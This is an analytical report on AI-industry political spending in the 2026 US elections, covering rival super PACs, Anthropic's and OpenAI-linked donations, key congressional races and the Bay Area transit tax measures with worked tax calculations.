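Two other proposals would restrain competitors more directly. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. It defends both as ways to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian governments, but whatever its motive, they would also slow Chinese companies that compete with it.

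Leading the Future's donors also have a financial interest. Its biggest backers invest in or help run AI companies, which would have fewer rules to follow if Congress canceled state laws and put little in their place.

### Who paid for each side

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to filings that Stan cites. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Some reporters credit the first $50 million to the firm instead of its founders, which blurs company money with personal money. The $75 million from these donors is about as much as the whole network had reported raising by June, which WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put at more than $75 million. Smaller donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

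The table below shows both sides' money over time. Leading the Future's figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Hashim and Irwin. The other side's figures come from Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a federal filing. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) covers both networks in the first quarter.

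| Date | Leading the Future | Public First Action and its super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $50.8 million raised, $49.6 million in hand | Public First super PAC: nothing in hand |
| End of March 2026 | Another $25 million raised | Nonprofit: more than $50 million in hand, by its own account; Defending Our Values: about $1.3 million in hand |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million in hand at the main super PAC, after it passed $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission | Public First super PAC: $3.9 million in contributions since January, $0.5 million in hand |
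| Mid-October 2026 | No new donations in the third quarter; $28.4 million spent on races; over $20 million in hand | Another $3 million for a super PAC backing Scott Wiener |

Both sides announced more money than appeared in their filings. In February, Axios reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million, but by April the network had disclosed only about $50 million. Part of the difference was money that donors had promised but not yet given, including a second $25 million from the Brockmans that never came. Carson's figure of more than $50 million for Public First Action is harder to check because the nonprofit does not file reports listing its donors. If the figure is right, at least $30 million came from donors other than Anthropic, the only one publicly known at the time.

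Leading the Future names its donors but has been less open about where their money went. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. When a payment goes to a new company with no public record, voters can't easily tell who finally received the money. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

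### The cryptocurrency industry's example

Leading the Future drew on the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against a few critics and gave smaller sums to many candidates who were likely to win anyway. When Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, lost in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit. The aim was partly to frighten other lawmakers, because a member of Congress who believes a super PAC can end careers may vote its way even if it spends nothing.

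*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the small donations reward friendly lawmakers and raise the PAC's win rate, which makes it look more powerful. In 2026 Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Brown returned to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to prevent it.

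The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter campaign finance law, makes the same comparison in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) and applies it to both AI networks. The report objects that a handful of donors can drown out everyone else with views on AI, including workers and independent experts. This criticism holds whichever side has the better policy, because rich donors who demand strict rules still have far more say than ordinary voters.

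### How the press reported Anthropic's first $20 million

Anthropic announced its first donation to Public First Action on February 12, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) said in its headline that the money was for candidates. Axios more accurately described the recipient as an advocacy group with ties to two super PACs that planned to back candidates. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the rival super PAC itself had received Anthropic's $20 million.

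Anthropic's press release encouraged this reading without stating it. It said that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts" and that Public First Action was working to fill the gap. Leading the Future was the best-known of those organizations and existed to elect candidates, so reporters reasonably took the gift as election money meant to counter its spending.

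An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer, a publication about AI politics, that the company had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, April). The gift was for educating the public about AI policy and promoting responsible development.

Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action mentioned the restriction in the two months after the announcement. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the federal law barring government contractors from making political contributions. The restriction would help Anthropic answer that question, but the company did not give this as its reason.

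Transformer pointed out that the mistake helped Public First Action. Because Anthropic appeared to be paying for campaigns, the group looked like a match for Leading the Future, and politicians who supported regulation could expect help if they were attacked. The reports may also have attracted other donors. Anthropic did not write the headlines, but it could have corrected them with one sentence. Its silence is hard to excuse because it asks the rest of its industry to be more transparent.

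Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million on July 21, bringing its total to $40 million. It wrote in the announcement that neither donation could go toward helping or defeating candidates at any level of government, while its April statement had covered only federal elections. Neither statement mentions ballot measures, so the published wording leaves open whether Public First Action could use the money for one.

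Even so, many later accounts still treated the $40 million as campaign money. The Campaign Legal Center reported in September that AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits in an effort to elect candidates, and it named Anthropic among the donors. Such a total combines Anthropic's restricted gifts with Brockman's unrestricted one, although only Brockman's could pay for an ad urging people to vote for a candidate.

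### What the restriction changes

A restricted gift can free a 501(c)(4)'s other money for campaigns and also raise its legal limit on campaigning. The limit rises with total spending because election work must not be the group's primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of what it spends.

Suppose that Public First Action had $30 million in unrestricted money from other donors and planned to spend everything it raised. That money alone would allow just under $15 million of election spending. Adding $20 million from Anthropic for public education would raise the total budget to $50 million and the limit on election spending to just under $25 million. The group could therefore spend up to $10 million more on elections without using any of Anthropic's money for them.

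In this example, an unrestricted $20 million would have produced the same limit of just under $25 million, so the restriction would not have reduced election spending. It would start to matter with the second gift, which would raise the total budget to $70 million and the limit to just under $35 million, because only the other donors' $30 million could go to elections. These sums are an illustration, since the true figures are private and the group's lawyers may have chosen a lower limit.

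The restriction matters more when the gift is compared with one to a super PAC, which can spend everything it receives on elections. If Anthropic had given $40 million to the Public First super PAC, all of it could have paid for advertisements about candidates.

It is also hard to separate education from campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and asking viewers to call his office in support of AI safeguards. Transformer noted that such advertisements do not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because they do not tell anyone how to vote. Gottheimer still got favorable publicity in an election year. Nobody outside the group can tell whether Anthropic's money paid for the advertisements.

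An outsider can check only part of Anthropic's account. Federal filings would reveal a direct gift from Anthropic to a super PAC. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a database that collects federal filings every six hours and follows contributions through intermediaries. But contributions usually can't be traced past a nonprofit. To confirm that Anthropic's money stayed out of elections, an outsider would need the gift agreements and Public First Action's accounts. When Transformer asked what share of its contributions the group could use for elections, its spokesperson did not say.

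In April, when Public First Action's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million, Transformer suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for campaigns. By late June, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million and Leading the Future and its allies had spent $22 million, according to Transformer's figures in Fortune (2026). The restriction on Anthropic's money did not leave Public First's side short of campaign funds, though it is unknown how much Anthropic's support for the nonprofit helped.

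### Personal gifts from Amodei and Brockman

Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Unlike Anthropic's gifts, this money could pay for campaigning. Public First's filing for April to June lists his gift and large gifts from several Anthropic employees. People who worked at Anthropic supplied about 92 percent of the super PAC's receipts that quarter.

The filing also shows that Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, its partner for Democratic races, between May 22 and June 12. The network was then backing Alex Bores in New York's June 23 primary. Public First submitted the filing on July 15, after New Yorkers had voted, and *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Amodei's gift the next day.

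Brockman's giving was much larger and caused more trouble. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The second half never arrived, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that the couple had no plans to give more. Brockman felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting its staff. The public did not learn of this until the end of September.

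OpenAI employees had criticized the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed for staff a blog post on the company's political activity. The published post said, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Brockman said the donation was personal, and in a May interview he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending decisions.

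OpenAI's account is accurate about the money. The donors reported for Leading the Future include OpenAI's president but not the company, so headlines that credit OpenAI with the super PAC's wins are wrong. But the president is among the super PAC's largest donors, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and chief political strategist, helped found it, according to Hashim and Irwin. Lawmakers will reasonably suspect that the super PAC's goals are close to the company's, and a blog post nine months after the launch was unlikely to change their minds.

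Anthropic has a similar problem. Amodei's gift was also personal, but it went to a super PAC allied with the nonprofit that Anthropic was funding. Anthropic openly supports that nonprofit's aims, whereas OpenAI disclaims the aims of Leading the Future.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for companies developing the most advanced AI. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat in the US House. Leading the Future set out to defeat him, and an Associated Press article published by Fortune (2026) attributed its opposition to anger over his AI legislation.

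Reports agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, but they differ on how much the other side spent. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, while AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives $19.26 million for all the pro-Bores groups with ties to Anthropic. The larger figure probably includes independent allies, such as the pro-Bores group of Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. The primary was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to AdImpact data cited in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

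Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent. In a concession speech quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores complained that some of the world's most powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". In a written statement, he put their spending at over $10 million, more than the amount reported for Leading the Future. He did not mention there that groups on the other side had spent roughly twice as much to support him.

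The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If the group spent the $8 million to keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, the spending failed. It may have done more to warn other state legislators, although they also saw that a legislator under attack could attract a great deal of support.

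Public First did no better, since it spent heavily and its candidate, Bores, lost. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Public First's side had wanted to say it elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* noted that it is unclear whether the attention helped or hurt Bores. Attack advertisements gave him a national profile as an opponent of the industry, but they also reached many voters who knew nothing else about the campaign.

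### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Public First had more success in California's 11th District, where State Senator Scott Wiener, who had long worked on AI safety legislation, ran against San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan to succeed Nancy Pelosi. In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener's campaign. That could have been more than Chan's entire campaign had, excluding outside groups' spending, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Wiener won on November 3.

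Both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing between parties cannot explain the result. The money may not have decided it either, because Wiener was a prominent state senator with a large local following and the October donation came three weeks before the vote.

Zhou identified the donor as the nonprofit and correctly described it as heavily backed by Anthropic, so a San Francisco voter could easily have concluded that Anthropic was paying to elect Wiener. But under the terms Anthropic described, its money could not legally have funded the $3 million contribution. The money had to come from other donors, and if the nonprofit gave it from its general funds, voters had no way to learn who they were.

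### What happened on November 3

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million. The trackers probably differ in which groups they include.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It entered three competitive races and lost all of them:

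- Darline Graham, a Republican, lost South Carolina's Senate race to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Press reports put Leading the Future's spending for Graham at $4.8 million. Gage found $3.2 million in federal records.
- Aaron Flint, a Republican, lost in Montana's 1st District, where the network had spent $590,428 in support.
- Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, lost in North Carolina's 1st District.

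The network did win one notable race, in Florida's 25th District, where it backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer.

Public First's results split by party. Besides Wiener, its winners included Democrats in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Its Republican House candidates lost in Alabama, Florida and two Texas districts. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the main exception.

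### Testing each side's claims

Leading the Future had advertised its success throughout the spring. Fox News reported in April on its "string of primary wins", and by summer 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Two others had not yet faced voters. This record is weak evidence of the network's influence, because many of these candidates were likely to win without its help. In Texas's 8th District, for instance, it spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who had President Trump's endorsement in a Republican primary. Two of the primary winners, Buckhout and Flint, lost in November.

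Some of Leading the Future's choices had little to do with its policy aims. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Its advertisements also appealed to partisans on both sides. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, a Think Big advertisement praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, another advertisement called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to such messages were choosing a partisan, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they wanted lighter AI regulation.

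The general election results suggest that party mattered more than AI money. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Leading the Future had done badly in competitive races. But all three of its losing candidates in those races were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates of both parties for the same policy reasons, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. Two smaller groups critical of the industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted 10 candidates in the general election. All 10 lost, but most of them were also Republicans.

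Local votes on data centers and an NBC exit poll provide better evidence that voters distrust the industry. The industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centers across 10 states, and 56 percent of voters in the exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. These figures suggest that public opinion would have been a problem for Leading the Future however much it spent. But neither measures support for safety testing or state AI laws, since people may oppose a data center because of noise or electricity prices.

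Figures that combine cryptocurrency and AI money also need careful reading. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, but Fairshake did not account for most of the defeats. It lost three competitive general election races, as many as Leading the Future, although its losses cost far more, at $58.6 million. According to the Intercept analysis, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. AI money was rarely tested against a strong opponent in November, and its largest test was in New York in June.

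Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and promised to return, saying that "2028 will show who actually cares". It will need new donors, because Brockman has stopped giving and Conway, according to an aide, regrets having given at all. Its three losses in three competitive general election races have also given lawmakers less reason to fear it, which matters if its strategy depends on that fear, as Fairshake's does.

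## The Bay Area transit taxes of 2026

Outsiders can examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's donations for public transit more easily than most of the AI money in the congressional races. The donations went to an ordinary campaign committee, and the tax they supported has published rates, so anyone can estimate what the tax would cost a company that helped pass it.

### Why Muni and BART ran short of money

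Muni is San Francisco's network of buses, light rail, streetcars and cable cars, and it provides more than 500,000 rides on a weekday. Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) runs the trains that link the city to its suburbs. Both lost riders and fare revenue when the COVID-19 pandemic emptied downtown offices in 2020. Local News Matters reported that by the end of May 2026, Muni's ridership had returned to about 75 percent of its pre-pandemic level on weekdays and 92 percent on weekends. The weaker weekday recovery suggests that remote work explains much of the loss.

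Temporary federal and state aid filled the gap for several years. SPUR (2025), a Bay Area urban policy nonprofit, expected that aid to last through the summer of 2026, with very little to follow it. A $590 million package of state loans gave the agencies more time but could not close their recurring deficits. Muni projected annual shortfalls of more than $300 million, even after deep cuts.

The agencies warned of severe cuts if voters rejected new taxes. Maxwell (2026) listed the main ones in *Voters Approve New Muni Tax and Nearly $1 Billion In Regional Transit*. BART had considered closing as many as 15 stations, reducing service hours by 70 percent and ending evening trains. Muni's plans included eliminating up to 20 routes, stopping service at 9 p.m. and laying off as many as 2,100 workers. Caltrain, the commuter railroad south of San Francisco, might have closed about a third of its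 stations and ended weekend service.

Opponents of the regional tax argued that officials were exaggerating the cuts to pressure voters. AC Transit's estimates give them some support. In January, the agency, which runs buses in the East Bay, warned that it might cut up to 37 percent of its service, according to Streetsblog SF's *3 million now in the bank to support signature gathering effort* (2026). By November, Maxwell reported a figure of 16 percent. The estimate could have fallen for ordinary reasons, such as new loans, and the two numbers may rest on different assumptions. Critics of the San Francisco tax argued instead that Muni's parent agency could trim its budget without cutting service, which would have required savings of more than $300 million a year.

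### The two taxes

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, led the campaign for Proposition H, a parcel tax that runs from July 1, 2027, to June 30, 2042. The city may use the revenue only for Muni service and for administering the tax, according to the San Francisco Ballot Simplification Committee's *Parcel Tax to Fund Muni Operations* (2026), the official plain-language summary. Supporters estimated that the tax would raise $160 million a year, and Maxwell gives a later estimate of $177 million.

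The second tax covers San Francisco and four neighboring counties: Alameda, Contra Costa, San Mateo and Santa Clara. State senators Scott Wiener and Jesse Arreguín wrote Senate Bill 63, the 2025 law that authorized it. It appeared on the ballot as the Regional Transit Measure, or RTM. It adds a sales tax of 1 percent in San Francisco and 0.5 percent in the other counties for 14 years. The revenue, close to $1 billion a year, goes to BART, Muni, Caltrain, AC Transit, the ferries and several smaller bus systems.

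Muni needed both taxes. Proposition H would cover about half of its gap and the regional tax most of the rest, according to *San Francisco Proposition H*, a voter guide from GrowSF, a local political group that supported the measure. That agrees with the supporters' estimate, since $160 million is 53 percent of $300 million.

Each tax came with some protection against waste. Under Proposition H, an independent efficiency review is due by April 2028, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, can amend or repeal the tax by majority vote. Senate Bill 63 requires an independent committee to oversee the regional spending, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the agencies must undergo reviews to find savings. The supervisors' power to repeal is the strongest of these protections on paper, but the threat is not very credible because they would then have to cover half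 of Muni's shortfall.

### Why a simple majority was enough

California's constitution requires two-thirds of voters to approve a special tax, meaning one for a specified purpose, when a local government puts it on the ballot. A special tax that citizens put on the ballot by gathering signatures now needs only a simple majority. In *California Cannabis Coalition v. City of Upland* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that a constitutional restriction on taxes imposed by a "local government" did not apply to taxes proposed by voters, and appeals courts then applied the same reasoning to the two-thirds rule.

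Both transit campaigns took that route. Supporters of the city tax needed 10,600 signatures and submitted about 18,500, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *2 Tax Measures, 1 Ballot* (2026). The regional campaign, Connect Bay Area, needed 186,000 and collected 305,895, according to Local News Matters' *Blown away regional transit tax measure gets enough signatures for November ballot* (2026).

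The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mass transit sales tax gets enough signatures to make November ballot* (2026) called this an "end-run" around the two-thirds requirement. That fairly describes the effect, but the campaign did not evade Senate Bill 63, which expressly authorized a voters' initiative. The regional campaign had a strong reason to avoid the higher threshold, because a poll for the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, the region's transportation planning agency, had found 59 percent support.

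The label "citizens' initiative" is less accurate for Proposition H. The mayor led the signature drive, wrote the official ballot argument in favor and gave his name to the campaign committee. California courts have not treated an official's involvement as a reason to restore the two-thirds rule. In 2021 an appeals court upheld another San Francisco tax whose official proponent was a city supervisor. In practice, a mayor with donors can choose the lower threshold by paying for a petition, which makes early contributors more valuable than if the mayor asked the supervisors to put a tax on the ballot.

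Antitax groups wanted to close this route. Local News Matters described an initiative pending in June, the Local Taxpayer Protection Act to Save Proposition 13, that would have extended the two-thirds requirement to special taxes proposed by citizens. It would also have canceled taxes that had already passed with a smaller share of the vote. Proposition 13, a 1978 measure, limits property taxes and is the source of the two-thirds rule.

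The November ballot included a related constitutional amendment, Proposition 43, which Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had carried in the Legislature. It was a separate text and may not have shared the initiative's terms, including the cancellation of earlier taxes. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, the best-known defender of Proposition 13, ran a supporting committee that had raised $852,828 by October 22, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). Another supporting committee reported $15.5 million. Opponents reported $10.4 million, including money given to committees that also campaigned on other measures.

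### What the AI companies gave

Anthropic was an early donor to Lurie's Muni committee. In April, Mission Local reported that the committee had raised more than $2.5 million, including $500,000 each from Anthropic, Airbnb and the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs. Unions had contributed $55,000 in total. By June, the committee's website listed its top funders as OpenAI, Anthropic and Ripple, at $500,000 each. OpenAI did not appear in the April report, which suggests that it gave later. The June list names only three funders, so Airbnb could be missing from it without having taken its money back.

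By the election, the campaign had raised more than $5 million. The two AI companies had each given $500,000, at most 10 percent of the total. In the spring, Anthropic had supplied nearly 20 percent of the money reported by then.

| Company | Committee for Proposition H | Campaign for the regional tax |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500,000, reported by April 2026; at most 10 percent of the final total | No gift found |
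| OpenAI | $500,000, reported by June 2026; at most 10 percent of the final total | No gift found |
| Meta | No gift found | Early donor, by January 2026; amount not established |
| Google | No gift found | No gift found |

The $500,000 figures come from the committee's own list of funders and press reports. The committee's filings with the San Francisco Ethics Commission, under number 1479782, are the authoritative record and would also give the exact dates.

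Meta gave to the regional campaign instead. Mass Transit's *Connect Bay Area sees early financial support for 2026 ballot* listed Meta among the major early donors when the campaign had raised nearly $3 million. The others were Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen, the biotechnology company Genentech, the engineering firm HNTB, the rail contractor Herzog, and a local of the Service Employees International Union. The campaign eventually raised more than $7.5 million, but Meta's share can't be calculated without the amount of its gift.

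No record of a gift from Anthropic to the regional campaign has surfaced. The campaign did not name the company among its major early donors in January, and Maxwell did not name it in November. Neither list was complete, so a smaller or later gift remains possible. The committee's state filings, under number 1483907, would show whether Anthropic gave.

Official figures put an upper limit on later gifts to city measures. The five largest donors on the San Francisco Ethics Commission's list were all individuals, and the fifth had given $750,000 by November 6. The commission adds up each donor's gifts across every committee formed for the city's measures. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each already given $500,000, neither could have added more than $250,000 by then, unless a committee had reported the same company under two names. This limit covers the mayor's other measures as well as Proposition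 H, but not the regional tax.

### The mayor's charter measures

Lurie also sponsored three measures to change the city charter, San Francisco's constitution. Proposition D changed the process for putting measures on the ballot, Proposition E concerned the city administrator's authority and city contracting, and Proposition F concerned the management of the executive branch. While the measures were being drafted, Mission Local reported that together they would move power from the supervisors and city commissions to the mayor and the city administrator. They would also make it harder for supervisors or the public to qualify a measure for the ballot, while Lurie himself was using the initiative process to pass a tax.

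These measures attracted far more money than the transit tax. The San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Mayor Lurie's Yes on D, E & F Committee* (2026) shows $13.49 million in contributions through October 22. Individuals gave $12.42 million, and the remaining $1.07 million came from companies, unions and other organizations.

No AI company was among the donors that the campaign disclosed to Mission Local in April. The largest donors were the venture capitalist Michael Moritz, who had pledged $2 million, and Larsen and his wife, Lyna Lam, who had given $2 million. AI companies could have contributed later, but their total could not have exceeded the $1.07 million that came from organizations, and each could have added at most $250,000 after its transit gift. AI executives could also have given their own money.

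### What Proposition H costs a house and an office building

The parcel tax starts with a flat charge and adds an amount for each square foot above a threshold. A single-family house of up to 3,000 square feet pays $129 a year, and about 95 percent of the city's residential properties pay that rate, according to the campaign. A nonresidential building pays a base of $799, plus:

- $0.76 for each square foot between 5,001 and 50,000;
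- $0.84 for each square foot between 50,001 and 250,000; and
- $0.99 for each square foot above 250,000, up to a maximum tax of $400,000.

The tax on a 250,000-square-foot office building, large enough for a company with well over a thousand employees, comes to $202,999 a year. The $799 base covers the first 5,000 square feet, the next 45,000 add $34,200, and the remaining 200,000 add $168,000. The table applies the official rates to other properties.

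| Property | Building area (square feet) | Tax in the first year | Tax per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2,000 | $129 | 6 cents |
| Large house | 4,000 | $549 | 14 cents |
| Apartment building | 50,000 | $9,024 | 18 cents |
| Office building | 50,000 | $34,999 | 70 cents |
| Office building | 250,000 | $202,999 | 81 cents |
| Office tower | 1,000,000 | $400,000 | 40 cents |

The tax per square foot is therefore much higher for large offices than for houses, up to about 449,000 square feet, where the maximum tax applies. Beyond that size, the tax per square foot falls, which favors the owners of the biggest towers.

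The $500,000 gift equals about two and a half years of the tax on the 250,000-square-foot building. Over all 15 years, the building would owe about $3 million before adjustments for inflation, or six times the gift. A building taxed at the maximum would owe $500,000 in 15 months and $6 million over 15 years.

The building's owner receives the bill, but commercial leases often pass property taxes on to tenants. A company that rents a large office on those terms was therefore campaigning for a tax that would cost it more than its donation. This weighs against the suspicion that AI companies were paying to make others bear the whole cost of transit. But $200,000 a year is a minor expense for a company that can give $500,000 to a local campaign, so its willingness to pay that much is weak evidence that it would accept a larger tax.

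Residential tenants can pay too. Owners of rent-controlled buildings may pass on up to half of the tax, to a maximum of $65 per unit per year, if they set the original rent before June 2027. In the apartment building in the table, with 50 such units, half the tax would be $90 a unit, so the $65 limit would apply. GrowSF objected to the exemption or discount for most homeowners aged 65 or older who live in their own homes. It argued that renters, young families and recent buyers would fund the buses while the state's most protected taxpayers again avoided paying. The criticism has some merit, because the relief depends on age, not income.

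### Why the companies gave

OpenAI has publicly given some of its reasons. In May 2025 it joined Salesforce, the Golden State Warriors, the San Francisco Giants and several business groups in asking for state transit funding. SPUR's *Business Coalition Public Transit Letter* (2025) warned that cuts would "undermine job access, slow economic activity, and weaken our recovery". It asked the state to keep service running for two years while the region prepared its own tax measure. OpenAI therefore supported transit funding well before it gave to the mayor's committee, but the letter does not explain why the company later chose that committee. Anthropic does not appear to have published any reasons for its gift.

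#### Employees' commutes

Muni and BART cuts would have affected staff at Anthropic's and OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Meta, which has its headquarters in Menlo Park, in San Mateo County, supported the tax that also pays for Caltrain. Each company's known gift went to a tax that would fund transit near its main offices, which is consistent with an interest in its employees' commutes.

A rough calculation suggests that the interest could be large enough to justify the gift. Suppose the cuts would have made 1,000 employees lose 20 minutes each working day. Over 230 days that is about 77,000 hours, worth $7.7 million a year at $100 an hour. If the company valued that time in full and counted only one year of benefits, $500,000 would be worth spending to raise the tax's chance of passing by about seven percentage points. Counting all 15 years, an increase of less than half a point would be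 enough.

A company gets the better service whether or not it donates, so this explanation holds only if the company believes its own money could change the result. That was plausible in the spring, when the campaign was still gathering signatures and Anthropic was supplying almost a fifth of its funds. It was less plausible by June, when the measure had qualified with the backing of the mayor, eight of the 11 supervisors, unions and state legislators.

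#### Goodwill with the mayor and other officials

A company may donate to earn goodwill even when its money is unlikely to change the result. Mayor Lurie's own committee received the donation, and he had called saving Muni "non-negotiable" in a January speech. A donor at the top of the committee's public list could expect the mayor to notice. Mission Local counted nearly 100 donors who had pledged $8.3 million in total to measures and candidates that Lurie backed.

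Other activity shows that the AI companies care about their standing in the city. In October, *Ex-Manny Yekutiel spokesman now works at Anthropic* (Pho, 2026) reported that several people from San Francisco politics had taken jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI. One week after the election, the San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic had committed $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, with a focus on San Francisco. This charitable commitment was a hundred times as large as the transit gift and came too late to influence the vote. It may reflect generosity, an interest in local goodwill or both.

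The Phoenix Project, a group critical of wealthy donors in city politics, cited the San Francisco Chronicle in naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the eight largest donors in Mayor Daniel Lurie's "funding machine". The group's *Mayor Daniel Lurie's Tangled Web* warned that relying on such donors to pay for city government work could lead to pay-to-play politics. The concern is reasonable, since officials may feel grateful to people who fund their projects. But Altman gave as an individual rather than for OpenAI, and the risk of favors does not show that any official granted one.

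No AI company appeared among the early donors to the charter measures, and the official totals make large later gifts unlikely. The measures would have increased the mayor's power, so they were an obvious place to give for companies that mainly wanted to please Lurie. The companies instead gave to the mayor's least divisive cause, which unions also backed. This suggests that they wanted to be seen supporting something popular and were less interested in advancing Lurie's whole agenda.

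A mayor has little say over AI safety rules, which come mainly from Sacramento and Washington, but the transit taxes also had the support of people who write such rules. Wiener, a leading author of AI legislation, co-wrote Senate Bill 63 and endorsed Proposition H, as did the city's two Assembly members, Matt Haney and Catherine Stefani. The gifts could have earned goodwill with them too. Nothing in the record connects either gift to a position on an AI bill. The equal gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI make a shared local motive more likely than a regulatory one, since Anthropic and the president of OpenAI were funding opposite sides in Congress.

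#### Taxes spread widely instead of taxes on business

Large employers may also have preferred these taxes to one aimed at them. Transform, a Bay Area transportation advocacy group, promoted a study in favor of a gross receipts tax on the largest 2 percent of businesses. Such a tax applies to revenue, not profit, so a company owes it even in years when it loses money.

The type of tax could matter considerably to a fast-growing AI company. On $1 billion of taxable receipts, a gross receipts tax of 0.02 percent would cost $200,000, about as much as the Proposition H tax on a 250,000-square-foot office building. A rate of 0.1 percent would cost $1 million. The parcel tax would also benefit such a company by not rising with its revenue.

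The timing of the gifts makes them poor evidence for this motive. Lawmakers settled on a regional sales tax in 2025, so by the time Meta gave to the campaign, voters could only choose between that tax and no regional tax. Lobbying against the gross receipts tax in 2025 would be much stronger evidence, but none has emerged for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. OpenAI's letter endorsed "a future regional measure", and its closing appeal did not specify the kind of tax.

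Proposition H also fits this motive only partly, because it charges large offices far more than houses. A simpler explanation, which needs fewer assumptions, is that the companies wanted Muni to have the money because of their interest in commutes. Their interest in local goodwill helps explain why they gave to a campaign that might have won without them.

### The sales tax and poorer households

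A sales tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend more of what they earn on taxable goods. Suppose one San Francisco household earns $50,000 and spends $15,000 of it on taxable purchases. The new 1 percent tax costs it $150, or 0.3 percent of its income. A household that earns $300,000 and spends $45,000 on taxable purchases pays $450, or 0.15 percent of its income. California exempts most groceries and does not apply sales tax to rent, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

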